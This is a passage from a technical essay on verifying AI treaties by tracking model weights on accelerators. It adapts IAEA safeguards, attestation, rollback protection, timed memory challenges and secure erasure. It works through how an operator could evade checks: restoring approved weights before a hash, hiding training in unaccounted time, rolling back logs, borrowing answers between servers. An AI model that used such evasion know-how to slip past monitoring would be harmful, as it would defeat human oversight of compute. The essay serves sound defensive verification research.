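A trusted execution environment might provide the missing continuity. An approved program with no instructions for changing the weights could hash them when it starts in March, then receive a secret from the verifier and keep it only in protected memory. Restarting the protected environment destroys the key to that memory, and the program could be written to erase the secret if an accelerator resets. If the program can still use the secret in November, it has run without interruption since March.

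This would be a digital version of the anti-evidence seal that Johnston's team proposed, because the operator has no copy of the secret. Every crash and software update would also destroy the secret, so the verifier would have to investigate restarts as the IAEA investigates broken seals. The method would fail completely if the operator found a way to read or alter the protected memory. The secret and the chip's defences would act as the seal. The hash would only establish what was inside when monitoring began, as an inspector's first measurement does.

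## Copying and restoring: where the analogy fails

Seals and accountancy work for plutonium because of three physical facts. An item can be in only one place at a time (uniqueness). Removing part of it leaves less behind (conservation). Opening its container leaves a permanent mark (irreversibility). None of these facts holds for model weights, but the verifier can look for a substitute for each in the hardware.

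### Uniqueness

An operator can keep the approved weights on the server, on a disk in the next room and in another country at the same time, and may not even need a second machine. According to Nvidia, its Rubin accelerator, now in full production, has 288 GB of memory. That is enough for five copies of the 50 GB share that each accelerator holds in the example.

The best reply to the copying problem is that weights do nothing without accelerators, and a server that inspectors have counted in one data centre cannot also be in a secret one. A treaty can therefore apply the nuclear method to the chips by tracking them from the factory, as Shavit proposed, but counting chips does not reveal what they are computing.

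Inspectors could also monitor what leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that passes through a data centre's cables so that an auditor can later demand to see the data. Searching for files of weights would not be enough, because an operator might encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking output, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns.

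### Conservation

If an operator copies 400 GB of weights, the original 400 GB remain, so comparing the amount before and after can't reveal the copy. Training a new model from the old one doesn't use up the old one either, whereas enriching uranium uses up the uranium that goes in.

Accelerator time does behave a little like uranium. The example server has eight accelerators and therefore 192 accelerator-hours a day. Nobody can store an unused hour or spend the same one twice, so a verifier could draw up a balance:

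unaccounted time = available time − declared inference − declared maintenance

If the operator declares 130 hours of inference and 4 of maintenance, 58 hours are left over. The operator will say the accelerators were idle, which is plausible because fewer people use a model at night.

Nuclear inspectors call this trick "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The plant operator takes some material and leaves it in the books as part of the unexplained remainder, hoping it will pass for measurement error. The IAEA accepts that it has little chance of detecting this at a plant with large measurement errors. In the example, the unexplained remainder is 30 per cent of the total, far more than at a plant that measures its plutonium to within one per cent. The AI operator could also exaggerate the hours of inference, which the verifier could discover only by checking the declared work itself.

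### Irreversibility

Someone who cuts a seal's wire cannot undo the cut. But if a program overwrites a 1 in memory with a 0 and later writes the 1 back, the memory holds exactly what it held before. An inspector who read all 50 GB would find no difference between weights that had been there since March and weights that had been written a minute ago.

Engineers could build a chip that records every write in a log that software cannot alter. Researchers have done this for very small devices, but the attestation reports they have described for Nvidia's accelerators include no such record for the weights. With today's hardware, a verifier has to assume that an operator can restore the weights without leaving a trace, and work out how long that would take.

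### How long restoring takes

An operator could keep a copy of the approved weights in the server's ordinary memory, load a training job onto the accelerators, and write the approved weights back before the next check. The H200s in the example server belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. According to Wccftech, a Hopper accelerator's link to the rest of the server carries 128 GB/s in both directions combined, which is 64 GB/s each way. Each of the eight accelerators has its own link, so they can all receive their shares of the weights at the same time.

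| Where the copy is | Speed (GB/s) | Time to restore 50 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Server memory, over an encrypted link | 10 | 5 s |
| Server memory, over a slower ordinary link | 24 | 2.1 s |
| Server memory, over the H200's link at full speed | 64 | 0.8 s |
| Server memory, over the next generation of that link | 128 | 0.4 s |
| The accelerator's own memory, on a Blackwell Ultra | 4,000 | 0.01 s |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured the encrypted speed with the accelerator in its protected mode. *JointServe* (2026), a system for running several models on one accelerator, reports the 24 GB/s figure and a load time of 0.63 seconds for a 15.2 GB model. The last row assumes that the accelerator has to read and write every byte, so it uses half of Nvidia's stated memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

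Restoring can be much slower with ordinary software. The default method in the *JointServe* comparison took 67.76 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, because it stopped the program, read the weights from disk and started everything again. A cheating operator would not do it that way, and honest companies are also trying to remove the delay, because they reload weights when demand rises or a machine fails. *FlashBoot* (2026) aims to reload large models across a whole rack in under a second. *C2CServe* (2026) switched between models in 50 milliseconds when the weights were already in the processor's memory, or 318 milliseconds for models with a more complex design. A treaty therefore can't rely on restoring to stay slow, and a verifier can't treat every reload as suspicious.

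If the verifier checks the server every hour on the hour, the operator loses very little training time. If his training job fills all 141 GB of each accelerator's memory, he needs 2.2 seconds to save it, and he can bring in the approved weights at the same time because the link works in both directions. The hash takes about 3 seconds, and reloading the job takes another 2.2. He can train for the other 99.8 per cent of the hour.

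### Checks at random times

The operator can no longer prepare for a check if he doesn't know when it will come. Suppose the verifier makes checks at random moments, at an average rate r, and the operator replaces the weights for a time D. The average number of checks in that time is rD, and the chance that there are none at all is exp(−rD). The chance of catching him is therefore:

1 − exp(−rD)

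With an average of one check an hour, a ten-minute substitution has about a 15 per cent chance of coinciding with a check. With an average of one check a minute, the chance is over 99.99 per cent.

A cheater gains nothing by splitting the work into short sessions, because the chance of being caught depends only on the total time. Ten minutes a day for thirty days adds up to five hours, and random checks averaging one an hour would catch him with a probability of 99.3 per cent.

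Large training runs take far longer than that, so a verifier would not need many checks to catch one. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If a run achieved 40 per cent of this, an illustrative figure, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need 69 hours for 10^25 operations, the amount above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A verifier who checked one of the centre's 12,500 servers at random each hour would make about 69 checks in that time and find the wrong weights at every one. If the operator used only a tenth of the servers, the run would take ten times as long, and the verifier could still expect to find the wrong weights about 69 times.

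However, this works only if the answer is due before the operator can restore the weights. If he can wait for a challenge, restore the weights in 0.8 seconds and still answer on time, the verifier will not catch him, no matter how often it sends challenges.

A deadline just above the normal three seconds would not solve this. An accelerator hashes about 17 GB/s with the method that Gan and Ghodsi tested, and the link delivers weights faster than that, at 64 GB/s. The operator would therefore finish only about 16 microseconds later than an honest one, which is the time it takes to deliver the first 1 MB block. He could even leave most of the training job in place and pass the approved weights through a small part of the memory, one block at a time.

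Nuclear inspectors also give operators some warning, if only because it takes time to get from the gate to the area they want to inspect. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of up to 5 per cent, the IAEA may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, partly to detect enrichment above that level. An operator who had rearranged the pipes between centrifuges would struggle to put them back in an hour or two, but one who had changed a model's weights could hide the evidence in less time than most checks take.

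### How long the evidence lasts

The IAEA has a term for what is missing here. The chance that inspectors carry out a check while there is something to find depends on how often they check and on the *persistence time*, the time during which evidence of the violation remains detectable. If the evidence lasts for a further time P after the violation ends, the formula for random checks becomes:

1 − exp(−r(D + P))

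A broken seal stays broken until an inspector comes, so one visit a year can be enough to reveal an opening that took ten minutes. Uranium particles on a wall can reveal work that ended long before. But once the operator has restored the original weights, the memory contains no evidence of the change, so P is zero and the evidence lasts only as long as the violation.

A verifier can therefore check more often or try to make the evidence last longer. In the example with a 15 per cent chance of detection, the same hourly checks would be practically certain to find a trace that lasted one day.

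### Time of check and time of use

Computer scientists have studied the same gap under the name "time of check to time of use". A program checks something and relies on it later, when it may have changed. Spoczynski and Melara, who try to shorten this gap for AI models, point out that a malicious device plugged into the server might write to the accelerator's memory without going through the processor.

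The most relevant research concerns small embedded devices that report on their own software. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of sensors that measure electricity use across a city. An attacker changes the sensors' software to report false readings, then restores the correct software just before the daily check. He doesn't need to know the schedule if he controls the network that carries the request for a check, because he can restore the software when he sees the request coming.

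They turn the problem into a game with exact rules:

1. The verifier chooses a starting time.
2. The attacker takes full control of the device's software.
3. At some later time, the verifier sends a challenge.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts his answer even though the memory differed from the approved contents at any moment since the starting time.

A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. This is close to a mathematical definition of continuity of knowledge for a computer's memory. A fresh hash does not meet this definition, because the attacker can win by restoring the memory before answering.

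#### Devices that check themselves

One response is to have the device check itself between the verifier's visits, much as a camera takes pictures between inspections. In *ERASMUS*, Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017) built a system in which the device hashes its memory at set times and stores each result with the time and a code computed from a secret key. Malware can delete or alter these records but cannot forge them, so the verifier will notice the tampering when it collects them. On a small computer running at 1 GHz, sending the stored records took 0.015 milliseconds, while a fresh check of 10 MB took 285.6 milliseconds.

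The attacker must not be able to change the clock. Otherwise he could delete a bad result after the device records it, set the clock back and leave, and the device would then record a good result for the same time.

Malware that arrives after one measurement and leaves before the next still goes undetected. Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key so that nobody else can predict them. They allow for a minimum interval, but this would give an attacker who noticed a measurement a safe period right after it. If the minimum were ten minutes, the operator of the example server would have ten minutes to train after every check. Making checks equally likely at every moment would remove this safe period.

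When a device starts its own checks, no incoming message warns the attacker. *SeED* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni, 2017) describes such a scheme, designed mainly to stop attackers from swamping devices with fake requests. But the attacker may control the device that has to start the check. *AttestLLM* therefore uses a timer inside the protected part of the processor to start it, and shuts down the application if an answer is late.

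There is no agreed interval between checks. Keylime, which checks computers remotely, does so every two seconds by default, according to *ESAU* (2026). *ESAU*'s own scheme, designed for large networks of small devices, uses an interval of thirty minutes to an hour because two seconds was hard to achieve on such networks.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon argue that frequent self-checks can never be a practical way to close the gap completely. The time between two checks would have to be shorter than the fastest possible attack. The share of the device's time left for useful work would then be less than:

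fastest attack ÷ (fastest attack + one check)

In one example, an attack takes a million processor cycles and a check of just 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million, so the device would have less than 22 per cent of its time left for its real work.

This objection is weaker for AI servers. A few random blocks are enough to reveal a different model, and checking 300 of them, spread over the eight accelerators, would take about 2 milliseconds. One such check a second would use 0.2 per cent of the server's time. At that rate the operator could not swap a job that fills the memory in and out between checks, because the swap takes 4.4 seconds. The verifier would still have to make sure that the blocks come from the accelerators' memory and not from a copy elsewhere.

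### A log of the last write

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon made the evidence last longer instead of checking more often. Their system, RATA, adds a small circuit that monitors the signals between the processor and the memory. Whenever anything writes to the part of the memory that holds the program, including components that bypass the processor, the circuit records the time where no software can change it. When the verifier asks for a check, the device includes the recorded time in its signed answer.

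The verifier then learns that the memory is correct and when it was last changed. If the last approved update was on 1 March and the log shows a write on 9 March, someone has changed the program. Restoring the original a second later doesn't hide the change, because restoring is also a write.

A second version works without a clock. At the first check after a change, the circuit stores that check's challenge. As long as later answers contain the same stored challenge, the verifier knows that nobody has written to the memory since that check. A newer stored challenge means the memory has changed, though the verifier can't tell exactly when.

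The researchers proved both versions secure under the rules of their game, provided the underlying attestation system is secure. They also used software to verify that the circuit's design has the properties the proof requires. The version with a clock made the processor's logic 1.4 per cent larger, and the version without one made it 3.8 per cent larger. The design also saved time, because a device whose memory has not changed can sign the 32-byte log entry instead of hashing all of its memory again. On a device with 8 KB of program memory, this took about 50 milliseconds instead of one second, according to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024).

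RATA is the closest digital equivalent of an active seal. Nobody appears to have built a version for an AI accelerator, which would be harder. The original device has a few kilobytes of program memory that rarely change. An accelerator holds 50 GB of weights next to temporary data that change all the time, so the circuit would need a way to identify which addresses to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that operators declare which memory locations hold the weights. This would help, but the verifier would still have to account for the spare memory.

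The proofs also assume that the attacker cannot physically alter the circuit or extract the key, but a state that owns the chip might be able to. The log would record every legitimate reload, so the operator would have to declare each one, as a nuclear operator declares maintenance behind an active seal.

### Rollback

A log is useful only if the operator cannot return it to an earlier state. Suppose a monitoring program on the server saves the log to disk. At 10:00 the log shows no writes since 1 March, and the operator copies the disk. He trains until 11:00, and the program records it. Then he switches off the server, restores the 10:00 copy and restarts the server. The restored log is genuine and carries a valid signature, but it has no record of the last hour.

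This is a rollback attack. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, pointed out that even if stored data is protected from being read or altered, a program may go wrong if someone gives it a correct but stale version. The paper called the missing property "state continuity" and presented the first system that fully ensured it. *ROTE*, by Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, adds a variant in which the attacker starts several copies of the same protected program. An operator might use one copy to record the training and another to answer the verifier.

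Rollback is still a problem with current hardware. Howard, Bao and colleagues (2025) write that trusted execution environments that protect a whole virtual machine do not stop someone from restoring its disk to an earlier state after a crash. They built Rollbaccine to add this protection without changing the application.

In most research on rollback attacks, the latest version of the data is the right one and the attacker wants to restore an old one. But under the treaty, the approved weights are the old version, so a check of the weights alone would pass after a rollback. Rollback protection therefore has to apply to the log or to a counter that can only increase.

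Matetic and colleagues argue that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, so they have several processors protect one another. This is less convincing if one operator owns all the processors, as it would under a treaty. The verifier could instead keep the counter on its own computer, and the monitoring program would have to advance it before allowing any change to the weights. If the connection failed, the server would have to stop loading models until the connection was restored.

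A monitoring program could also avoid rollback by keeping its record only in protected memory and never saving it to disk, but it would then lose the record in every power cut. Strackx and Piessens note in *Ariadne* that real systems crash and lose power unexpectedly, and that a protected program must afterwards either recover its last saved state or stop if it detects tampering. A treaty would need to specify when each kind of server should recover or stop, because frequent stops cost the operator money and a flawed recovery could let the operator erase an hour of the record.

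### Borrowing

Nuclear plant operators can also cheat by making one item count twice. If inspectors visit one reactor on Monday and another on Wednesday, the operator can move fuel assemblies from the first to the second on Tuesday. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it by inspecting both facilities at the same time, or within a short period. An assembly cannot be at two reactors at once, so inspectors will find assemblies missing from one of them.

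Unlike a facility that lends nuclear material, a server that shares its weights still has all of them. One server can keep the approved model and answer challenges for others that are training. A training server forwards its challenge to that server, which sends back the hash. If the operator can get the training server to sign this hash, the verifier will have a valid signature from the right machine on a hash that another machine computed.

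Simultaneous checks still make this harder. The verifier can send every server a different challenge, so the lender must compute a separate hash for each one. Each full hash takes about three seconds, so one lender would need over ten hours to answer for all 12,500 servers in the data centre. If all the answers are due within a minute, one lender can answer for about twenty servers. Quick checks of 300 blocks would be much less effective, because a single lender could answer for the whole data centre in about half a minute.

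Even so, the operator could have each training server compute its own hashes from a copy in its ordinary memory, without borrowing from elsewhere. A simultaneous check of nuclear facilities proves that the full amount of material exists, but a simultaneous check of AI servers proves only that the operator had enough computing power to produce the answers in time.

Malware that moves between devices to avoid checks poses the same problem for networks of small devices. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes a method meant to start the checks on all devices at the same time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show that simultaneous checks aren't necessary if every device logs its last write. Each correct answer then covers the period from the device's last write until the verifier sent the request, and the verifier can look for a time common to all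 these periods.

Suppose three servers with such logs give correct answers:

| Server | Last write | Request sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 02:00 | 09:00 |
| B | 05:00 | 09:10 |
| C | 04:00 | 09:20 |

All three held the approved weights from 05:00, the time of the latest write, until 09:00, the time of the earliest request. If C's last write had been at 09:05, there would be no such period. The operator could have trained on C until 09:05, then restored the approved weights and started training on A, which had already passed its check.

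The IAEA sometimes replaces simultaneous inspections at fuel fabrication plants with random inspections at short notice. The plant operator sends in operating data in near real time, and inspectors can compare what they find with what the operator has already declared. An AI operator could similarly declare every few minutes which model each server was running. The operator would have to make each declaration before knowing which servers the verifier would choose to check, but a false declaration would still go undetected if the operator could restore the declared weights before the check.

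### What a new hash can repair

If monitoring fails at an AI data centre, a new hash restores the verifier's knowledge of the weights within seconds but doesn't show what happened while monitoring was down. As with Iran's centrifuges, the verifier would be starting a new record, and the gap in the old one would remain.

For some purposes, inspectors only need to know which model a server holds now. If a treaty requires the server to run only a model that has passed a safety test, a new hash shows that the server has that model again, and any harm is limited to what another model did during the gap in monitoring. But if a new model was trained during the gap, the operator can keep it on a disk and use it for years.

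If the verifier knows how many accelerators there are, it can at least calculate the most training that could have happened during a gap. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 accelerators could perform about 10^23 operations in forty minutes, one per cent of the 10^25 in the EU's rule. In four days they could perform 1.4 × 10^25. Inspectors at a closed nuclear repository would reason similarly from how long it takes to dig. A treaty could ignore an occasional gap of a few minutes, as long as somebody kept track of the total time. The calculation does not cover small but important changes, such as retraining a model to remove its safety behaviour, which takes far less computing than building the model.

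Even a perfect record of the weights would leave some training undetected, because an operator can compute gradients on one server and use them to update a model somewhere else.

The IAEA's rule that a new measurement settles an anomaly would be a poor one to copy for AI weights. If a treaty let a matching hash settle an anomaly, the operator could clear himself every time by restoring the approved weights before the hash was taken.

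## Timed memory challenges, filled memory and verified erasure

An operator who can restore the approved weights in under a second will pass any hash check that gives him a second's notice. The verifier can make this harder by demanding data so quickly that only the right memory can supply it, or by filling the spare memory so that nothing else fits. Neither test needs a signature from the operator's chips, so stolen keys would not help him. Accelerators that block writes to the weights would also help, but they would require new hardware, while these tests could run on machines companies already own.

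### Asking for data at short notice

In a timed challenge, the verifier picks a random location in memory, asks for its contents and measures how long the answer takes. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere, the server has to fetch it first and the answer comes late. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, gives these approximate times for reading a small piece of data:

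| Where the data is | Time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| The server's own ordinary memory | 0.07–0.2 |
| Memory in a neighbouring server | 1–2 |
| One of the fastest data-centre disks | 3 |

A delay of one or two microseconds is measurable if the rest of the connection is steady. On a carefully tuned connection, the timing of the server's network card varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the extra delay would be about ten times the noise. The verifier needs its own clock close to the server, because every switch between them adds noise. In June 2026, the working paper's author knew of no demonstration that such a probe could distinguish one server's memory from another's.

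Fast links between machines make the test less precise. *A System Overview* calls a set of places a "response-time domain" if their response times are too similar for the verifier to tell them apart. The eight accelerators in the example server are probably one domain, because their links let each read the others' memory quickly. The operator could then pack all 400 GB of approved weights into three accelerators, which hold 423 GB between them, and use the other five for training. Every challenge about the weights would still get a prompt answer. To prevent this, the verifier has to account for all the memory in a domain together.

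Small reads also do little to detect a copy in the server's ordinary memory, which is about as close to the network card as the accelerators are. But an accelerator can read its own memory far faster than it can load data over the link from the server. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, puts the memory speed of Nvidia's H100 at roughly 3,000 GB/s, nearly 50 times the link's 64 GB/s. Reading 50 GB of weights would take 17 milliseconds from the accelerator's own memory and 0.8 seconds over the link. The verifier can exploit this difference with a challenge that makes the accelerator read a lot of memory but do little calculation. An ordinary hash is unsuitable because the accelerator would calculate it more slowly than the link can deliver the data, which would hide the delay.

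### An experiment on an H100

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by putting 60 GB of random data on an H100 and sending it challenges at random moments, up to two minutes apart. To answer, the accelerator had to run Argon2id, a function that reads memory in an unpredictable order, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. Across 550 measurements, answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the random data was in the server's ordinary memory than when it was on the accelerator.

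They then ran language models on the same accelerator. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit beside the random data and pushed some of that data into ordinary memory, which visibly slowed the model's answers. The checks had a negligible effect on the speed and power use of a model that did fit. The main drawback was that the model could not use the 60 GB.

The verifier could measure a gap of 350 milliseconds from another city. But the experiment compared data entirely on the accelerator with data entirely off it. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, an operator who moved only 1 GB would answer about 6 milliseconds late, which would be much harder to detect over a long connection. Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for a late answer or work out how often the test would miss a cheat or accuse an honest operator.

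Another accelerator could also answer for the one under test. To make this harder, the researchers propose mixing in the tiny rounding errors characteristic of each model of GPU. This would rule out help from a different kind of chip, but not from another H100. They accept this limitation, but it could matter under a treaty, where the operator may own thousands of identical accelerators. Simultaneous challenges would help, as they do against borrowing.

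Monfared and colleagues also tried keeping the processor busy with puzzles instead of occupying its memory. One type multiplied large matrices, as AI models do, and its answers slowed more when a larger model was running. The slowdown shows that the accelerator is doing something else, but not whether it is training or inference. The puzzles also used a lot of power and slowed the model down, so they would be an expensive way to monitor a working data centre.

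### How much memory the operator can spare

The example server uses part of its 728 GB of spare accelerator memory for users' conversations. If they take up 200 GB in the busiest hour, an illustrative figure, the verifier can have the other 528 GB filled with random data.

The data has to be random so that the operator can't compress it, as he could anything with a pattern. For example, he could replace 528 GB of zeros with a one-line note that they were all zeros and still answer every challenge correctly.

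| Job | Memory needed | With 728 GB free | With 200 GB free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a second model of the same size | 400 GB | Fits | Does not fit |
| Training all 400 billion weights | 6,400 GB | Needs 9 servers | Needs 32 servers |
| Training an adapter with 4 billion numbers | 64 GB | Fits | Fits |

These figures exclude the intermediate results of training, which would add to the last two rows. They also apply only if the approved weights stay in place. If the operator removed both the weights and the random data, six servers would have enough memory for full training, but the operator would fail the challenges.

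To run the second model, the operator would have to delete at least 200 GB, or 38 per cent, of the random data. Ten blocks sampled at random would then include at least one missing block 99 per cent of the time. He could instead try to make room by compressing the approved weights, since they are not random. Shrinking them by a tenth would free 40 GB.

Filling the memory does not rule out full training in a large data centre. With 12,500 servers, the operator could form 390 groups of 32 and train in the memory meant for conversations. But those servers could serve few users while training, and they would have to exchange a lot of data. The verifier could notice the reduced service or the extra traffic if it also checked the declared inference or monitored the cables.

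Adapters are harder to prevent. At night, when conversations might need only 50 GB, the verifier could fill the remaining 678 GB and leave too little room for the adapter in the table. But an adapter a tenth as large would need only 6.4 GB, less than the normal variation in users' demand. Filling memory therefore works better against a second large model than against small changes to the approved one.

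It also has a commercial cost. A server with more free memory can handle more conversations at once, so an honest operator would rather use all 728 GB. Filling the accelerators' memory is also not enough, because an operator can keep gradients and running averages in the server's ordinary memory or on its disks and bring them in when needed, which slows training but does not stop it.

### Proofs of secure erasure

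The verifier can occasionally have the operator overwrite everything in memory, as an alternative to keeping spare memory full during normal operation. This would erase any training run in progress unless the operator had saved it elsewhere. The method comes from research on removing malware from small devices without having to find it.

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), introduced the first such protocol. It has four steps:

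1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory.
2. The device stores them all and sends them back.
3. The verifier sends the software that the device should run.
4. The device confirms that it has received the software.

If the device returns every random bit correctly, it must have stored all of them, which leaves no room for malware. The argument does not rely on cryptography and would hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It assumes that the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help. A device with hidden memory could store the random bits there, and one with a radio could pass them to an accomplice. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the radio during the test.

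Sending all the data back is slow, so they also designed a version with a short reply. The device computes a code from all the random data, using the last bits it receives as the key, so it has to store everything until those bits arrive. With a plain hash, the device could compute the reply as the data arrived and store almost nothing.

They tested this version on a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory. Receiving the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the code took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method. To save time, the device could compute the code from a random sample of blocks. In their example, one per cent of 5,120 blocks are missing and the verifier checks 512. They put the chance of detection at 99.94 per cent, but their formula gives about 99.4 per cent, so cheating would go undetected about ten times as often as they stated.

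To avoid sending so much data, later researchers had the verifier send a short seed, from which the device computes the random-looking data itself. But the device could then keep only the seed and compute each answer when the verifier asks for it. The data must therefore take longer to recompute than the verifier is willing to wait. According to Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, a design from 2011 achieved this but took four times as long whenever the memory doubled. A faster design from 2014 could guarantee the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory.

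Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, found a way to erase nearly all of it. The device fills each location with a value that depends on values it has already computed:

value at a location = hash(location number, values at certain earlier locations)

To recompute a missing value, the device must first recompute the values it depends on, which in turn depend on others, and so on. The researchers chose the pattern of dependencies so that this takes a long time for every value the verifier might request. The verifier then asks for random values in many quick rounds and times each reply. Because an accomplice farther away would answer too late, the device no longer has to be completely isolated.

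The guarantee depends on the number of rounds. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 rounds are enough to show that a device with 8 KB of memory has erased 90 per cent of it, with a one in a thousand chance that a cheating device passes. If the verifier could confirm erasure of only the same share of the memory in the example server's accelerators, 113 GB would remain unverified, which is enough to train an adapter.

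Gil-Pons and colleagues were also the first to compare these protocols on real hardware. They ran seven on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 KB of memory, connected to a laptop by Bluetooth. All seven were feasible, although slow devices needed several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting, and connection speed mattered more than earlier theoretical work had suggested.

### Wiping an AI server

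An AI server has millions of times as much memory as these devices. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that the engineering company Amodo Design has begun to adapt the method of Bursuc and colleagues. The team first erased a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, overwriting more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory and all of an attached disk. The main difficulty was deciding which memory to leave alone, because the computer crashed whenever the program overwrote part of the operating system.

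The team then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200 accelerators. Filling 130 GiB of memory takes about 4.4 billion values of 32 bytes each. But the server has to compute about 2,000 times that number, because the method also requires intermediate values that it later discards. At 41 million hashes a second, this would take more than 60 hours.

Dividing the memory into smaller chunks, each with its own pattern of dependencies, makes the wipe much faster. But if the chunks are too small, a cheat could recompute a missing value before the deadline. The team assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the server's processor can compute about 40,900 hashes, and designed the scheme so that recomputing a missing value would take at least 65,536. With these settings, it estimated that wiping one compute tray of a GB200, an Nvidia system that combines processors and accelerators, would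 take 43 minutes.

This estimate leaves out the disks. The team's test disk was rated to write 4,000 MB/s but slowed to 70 to 180 MiB/s after about 12 GiB. Filling 1 TB took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, though writing to several disks at once might be faster. *A System Overview* likewise estimates tens of minutes for the fast memory of a whole pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators, and hours for its disks. It cites Amodo's work, so its estimate is not independent.

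The verifier could also send the random data instead of having the servers compute it. samdorey estimates that a full rack would need 500 TB, which would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit connection.

All the memory has to be full at the same time, because an operator who wiped one tray after another could move his training data to a tray he had already wiped. The one-millisecond deadline prevents recomputation, but it does not prevent the operator from fetching data stored elsewhere. A neighbouring server can supply data in a microsecond or two, so hundreds of exchanges would fit within the deadline. The verifier would have to shorten the deadline drastically or physically disconnect the pod from everything outside it during the wipe.

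Some memory can't be wiped, because it holds the program that carries out the wipe. The team expects to reduce this to less than 1 GiB. That is far too little for the example model, but it could hold a finished adapter with 400 million numbers, which takes up only 0.8 GB at two bytes each.

Wiping still limits how much training the operator can do. At the speed assumed earlier for the H200, an isolated pod of 300 accelerators could perform about 10^22 operations in a day, a thousandth of the 10^25 in the EU's rule. If the verifier wiped the pod every day and nothing could leave it unnoticed, no training run there could exceed about 10^22 operations. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up three per cent of the pod's working time, plus the time to reload the approved model. Wiping disks every day would be impractical, so the pod would need to have none, or keep them outside, where the verifier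 can monitor the traffic. The operator could still easily make small changes to an existing model within a day.

### Whether software alone is enough

The LessWrong note considers whether a computer's owner could use cryptography to prove that a GPU is doing little besides an allowed computation. The first case is a GPU that is supposed to be idle. The verifier fills 99 per cent of its memory with random bits and asks for them back at the end.

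The operator could still use that memory in the meantime if he could undo every change. Computer scientists call this catalytic computation because the borrowed data, like a chemical catalyst, comes out unchanged. The note's author thinks this is probably not very useful for cheating. Restoring random data is harder than restoring approved weights when the operator has no other copy.

Sending so much data is again impractical, so *notes on software based compute usage verification* proposes a version with short messages. The GPU fills its memory with data that is slow to compute from a seed. The verifier then keeps sending new random numbers. The GPU has to expand each one into a string as long as the stored data and report whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd or even. The verifier raises an alarm if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as it should. A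 cheater has a one in two chance of guessing each answer, so the chance of guessing twenty in a row is about one in a million.

The operator could keep part of the data on a disk and fetch it as needed. Whether this works depends on how long the GPU needs for an honest answer. If the verifier has to allow one second, a disk that delivers 10 GB/s can supply 10 GB, about a tenth of an H100's memory, and the faster link to the server's memory could supply 64 GB. The operator could also have the server's CPU do part of the calculation. The author calls the defence against this "fairly dicey" and suggests using matrix multiplication, where GPUs have a much larger advantage over CPUs. Nobody had tested the scheme on an H100 when the note appeared.

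Proving that a GPU performs only inference is much harder. The note sketches a method in which the GPU runs a scrambled version of the approved program on scrambled data. The operator can run the next step but cannot understand or change it, and the memory always looks random to him. This relies on program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that would slow the computation enormously. The author offers the method as a conjecture and warns that the note probably contains major errors.

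The author also doubts that the problem needs a cryptographic solution. Two rival states could put their GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would work together to set up each GPU. This would be simpler if both states agreed to keep their hardware there and could protect it afterwards. Software can plausibly show that a GPU in the operator's own buildings is idle, but it cannot yet practically show that the GPU does only inference.

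### What inspectors still have to check on site

Even to test an idle GPU, the verifier has to know how much memory there is, how fast the links are and which other machines are within reach. No message from the GPU can establish these facts. Perito and Tsudik remarked that one could easily prove that software checks are impossible in general if the attacker can modify the hardware.

To know the total memory, inspectors would have to count more than accelerators. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey lists wiping them as an unsolved problem. An operator could add an undeclared memory module, or replace a link with a faster one so that distant data arrives in time. Inspectors would have to open a sample of servers, compare them with the declared design, and seal the cases afterwards. Hidden memory could be very small, since a fingernail-sized memory card can hold all 400 GB of the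 example model.

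## Continuous records: network taps, logs and re-execution

Inspectors can count a server's memory and seal its case, but data still passes through the network cable. The verifier can record this traffic, much as a camera on a vault's only door records what goes in and out. It can later pick recorded answers at random and have the approved model rerun on the same questions to see whether the answers match.

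*A System Overview*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, contains the fullest design of this kind. The system is meant for a hypothetical agreement between two rival states with highly skilled hackers. It has to work with existing AI hardware and add less than 10 per cent to the hardware's cost, ideally less than 1 per cent. The design is still a draft, and nobody has built the whole system.

### One request, from the tap to the audit room

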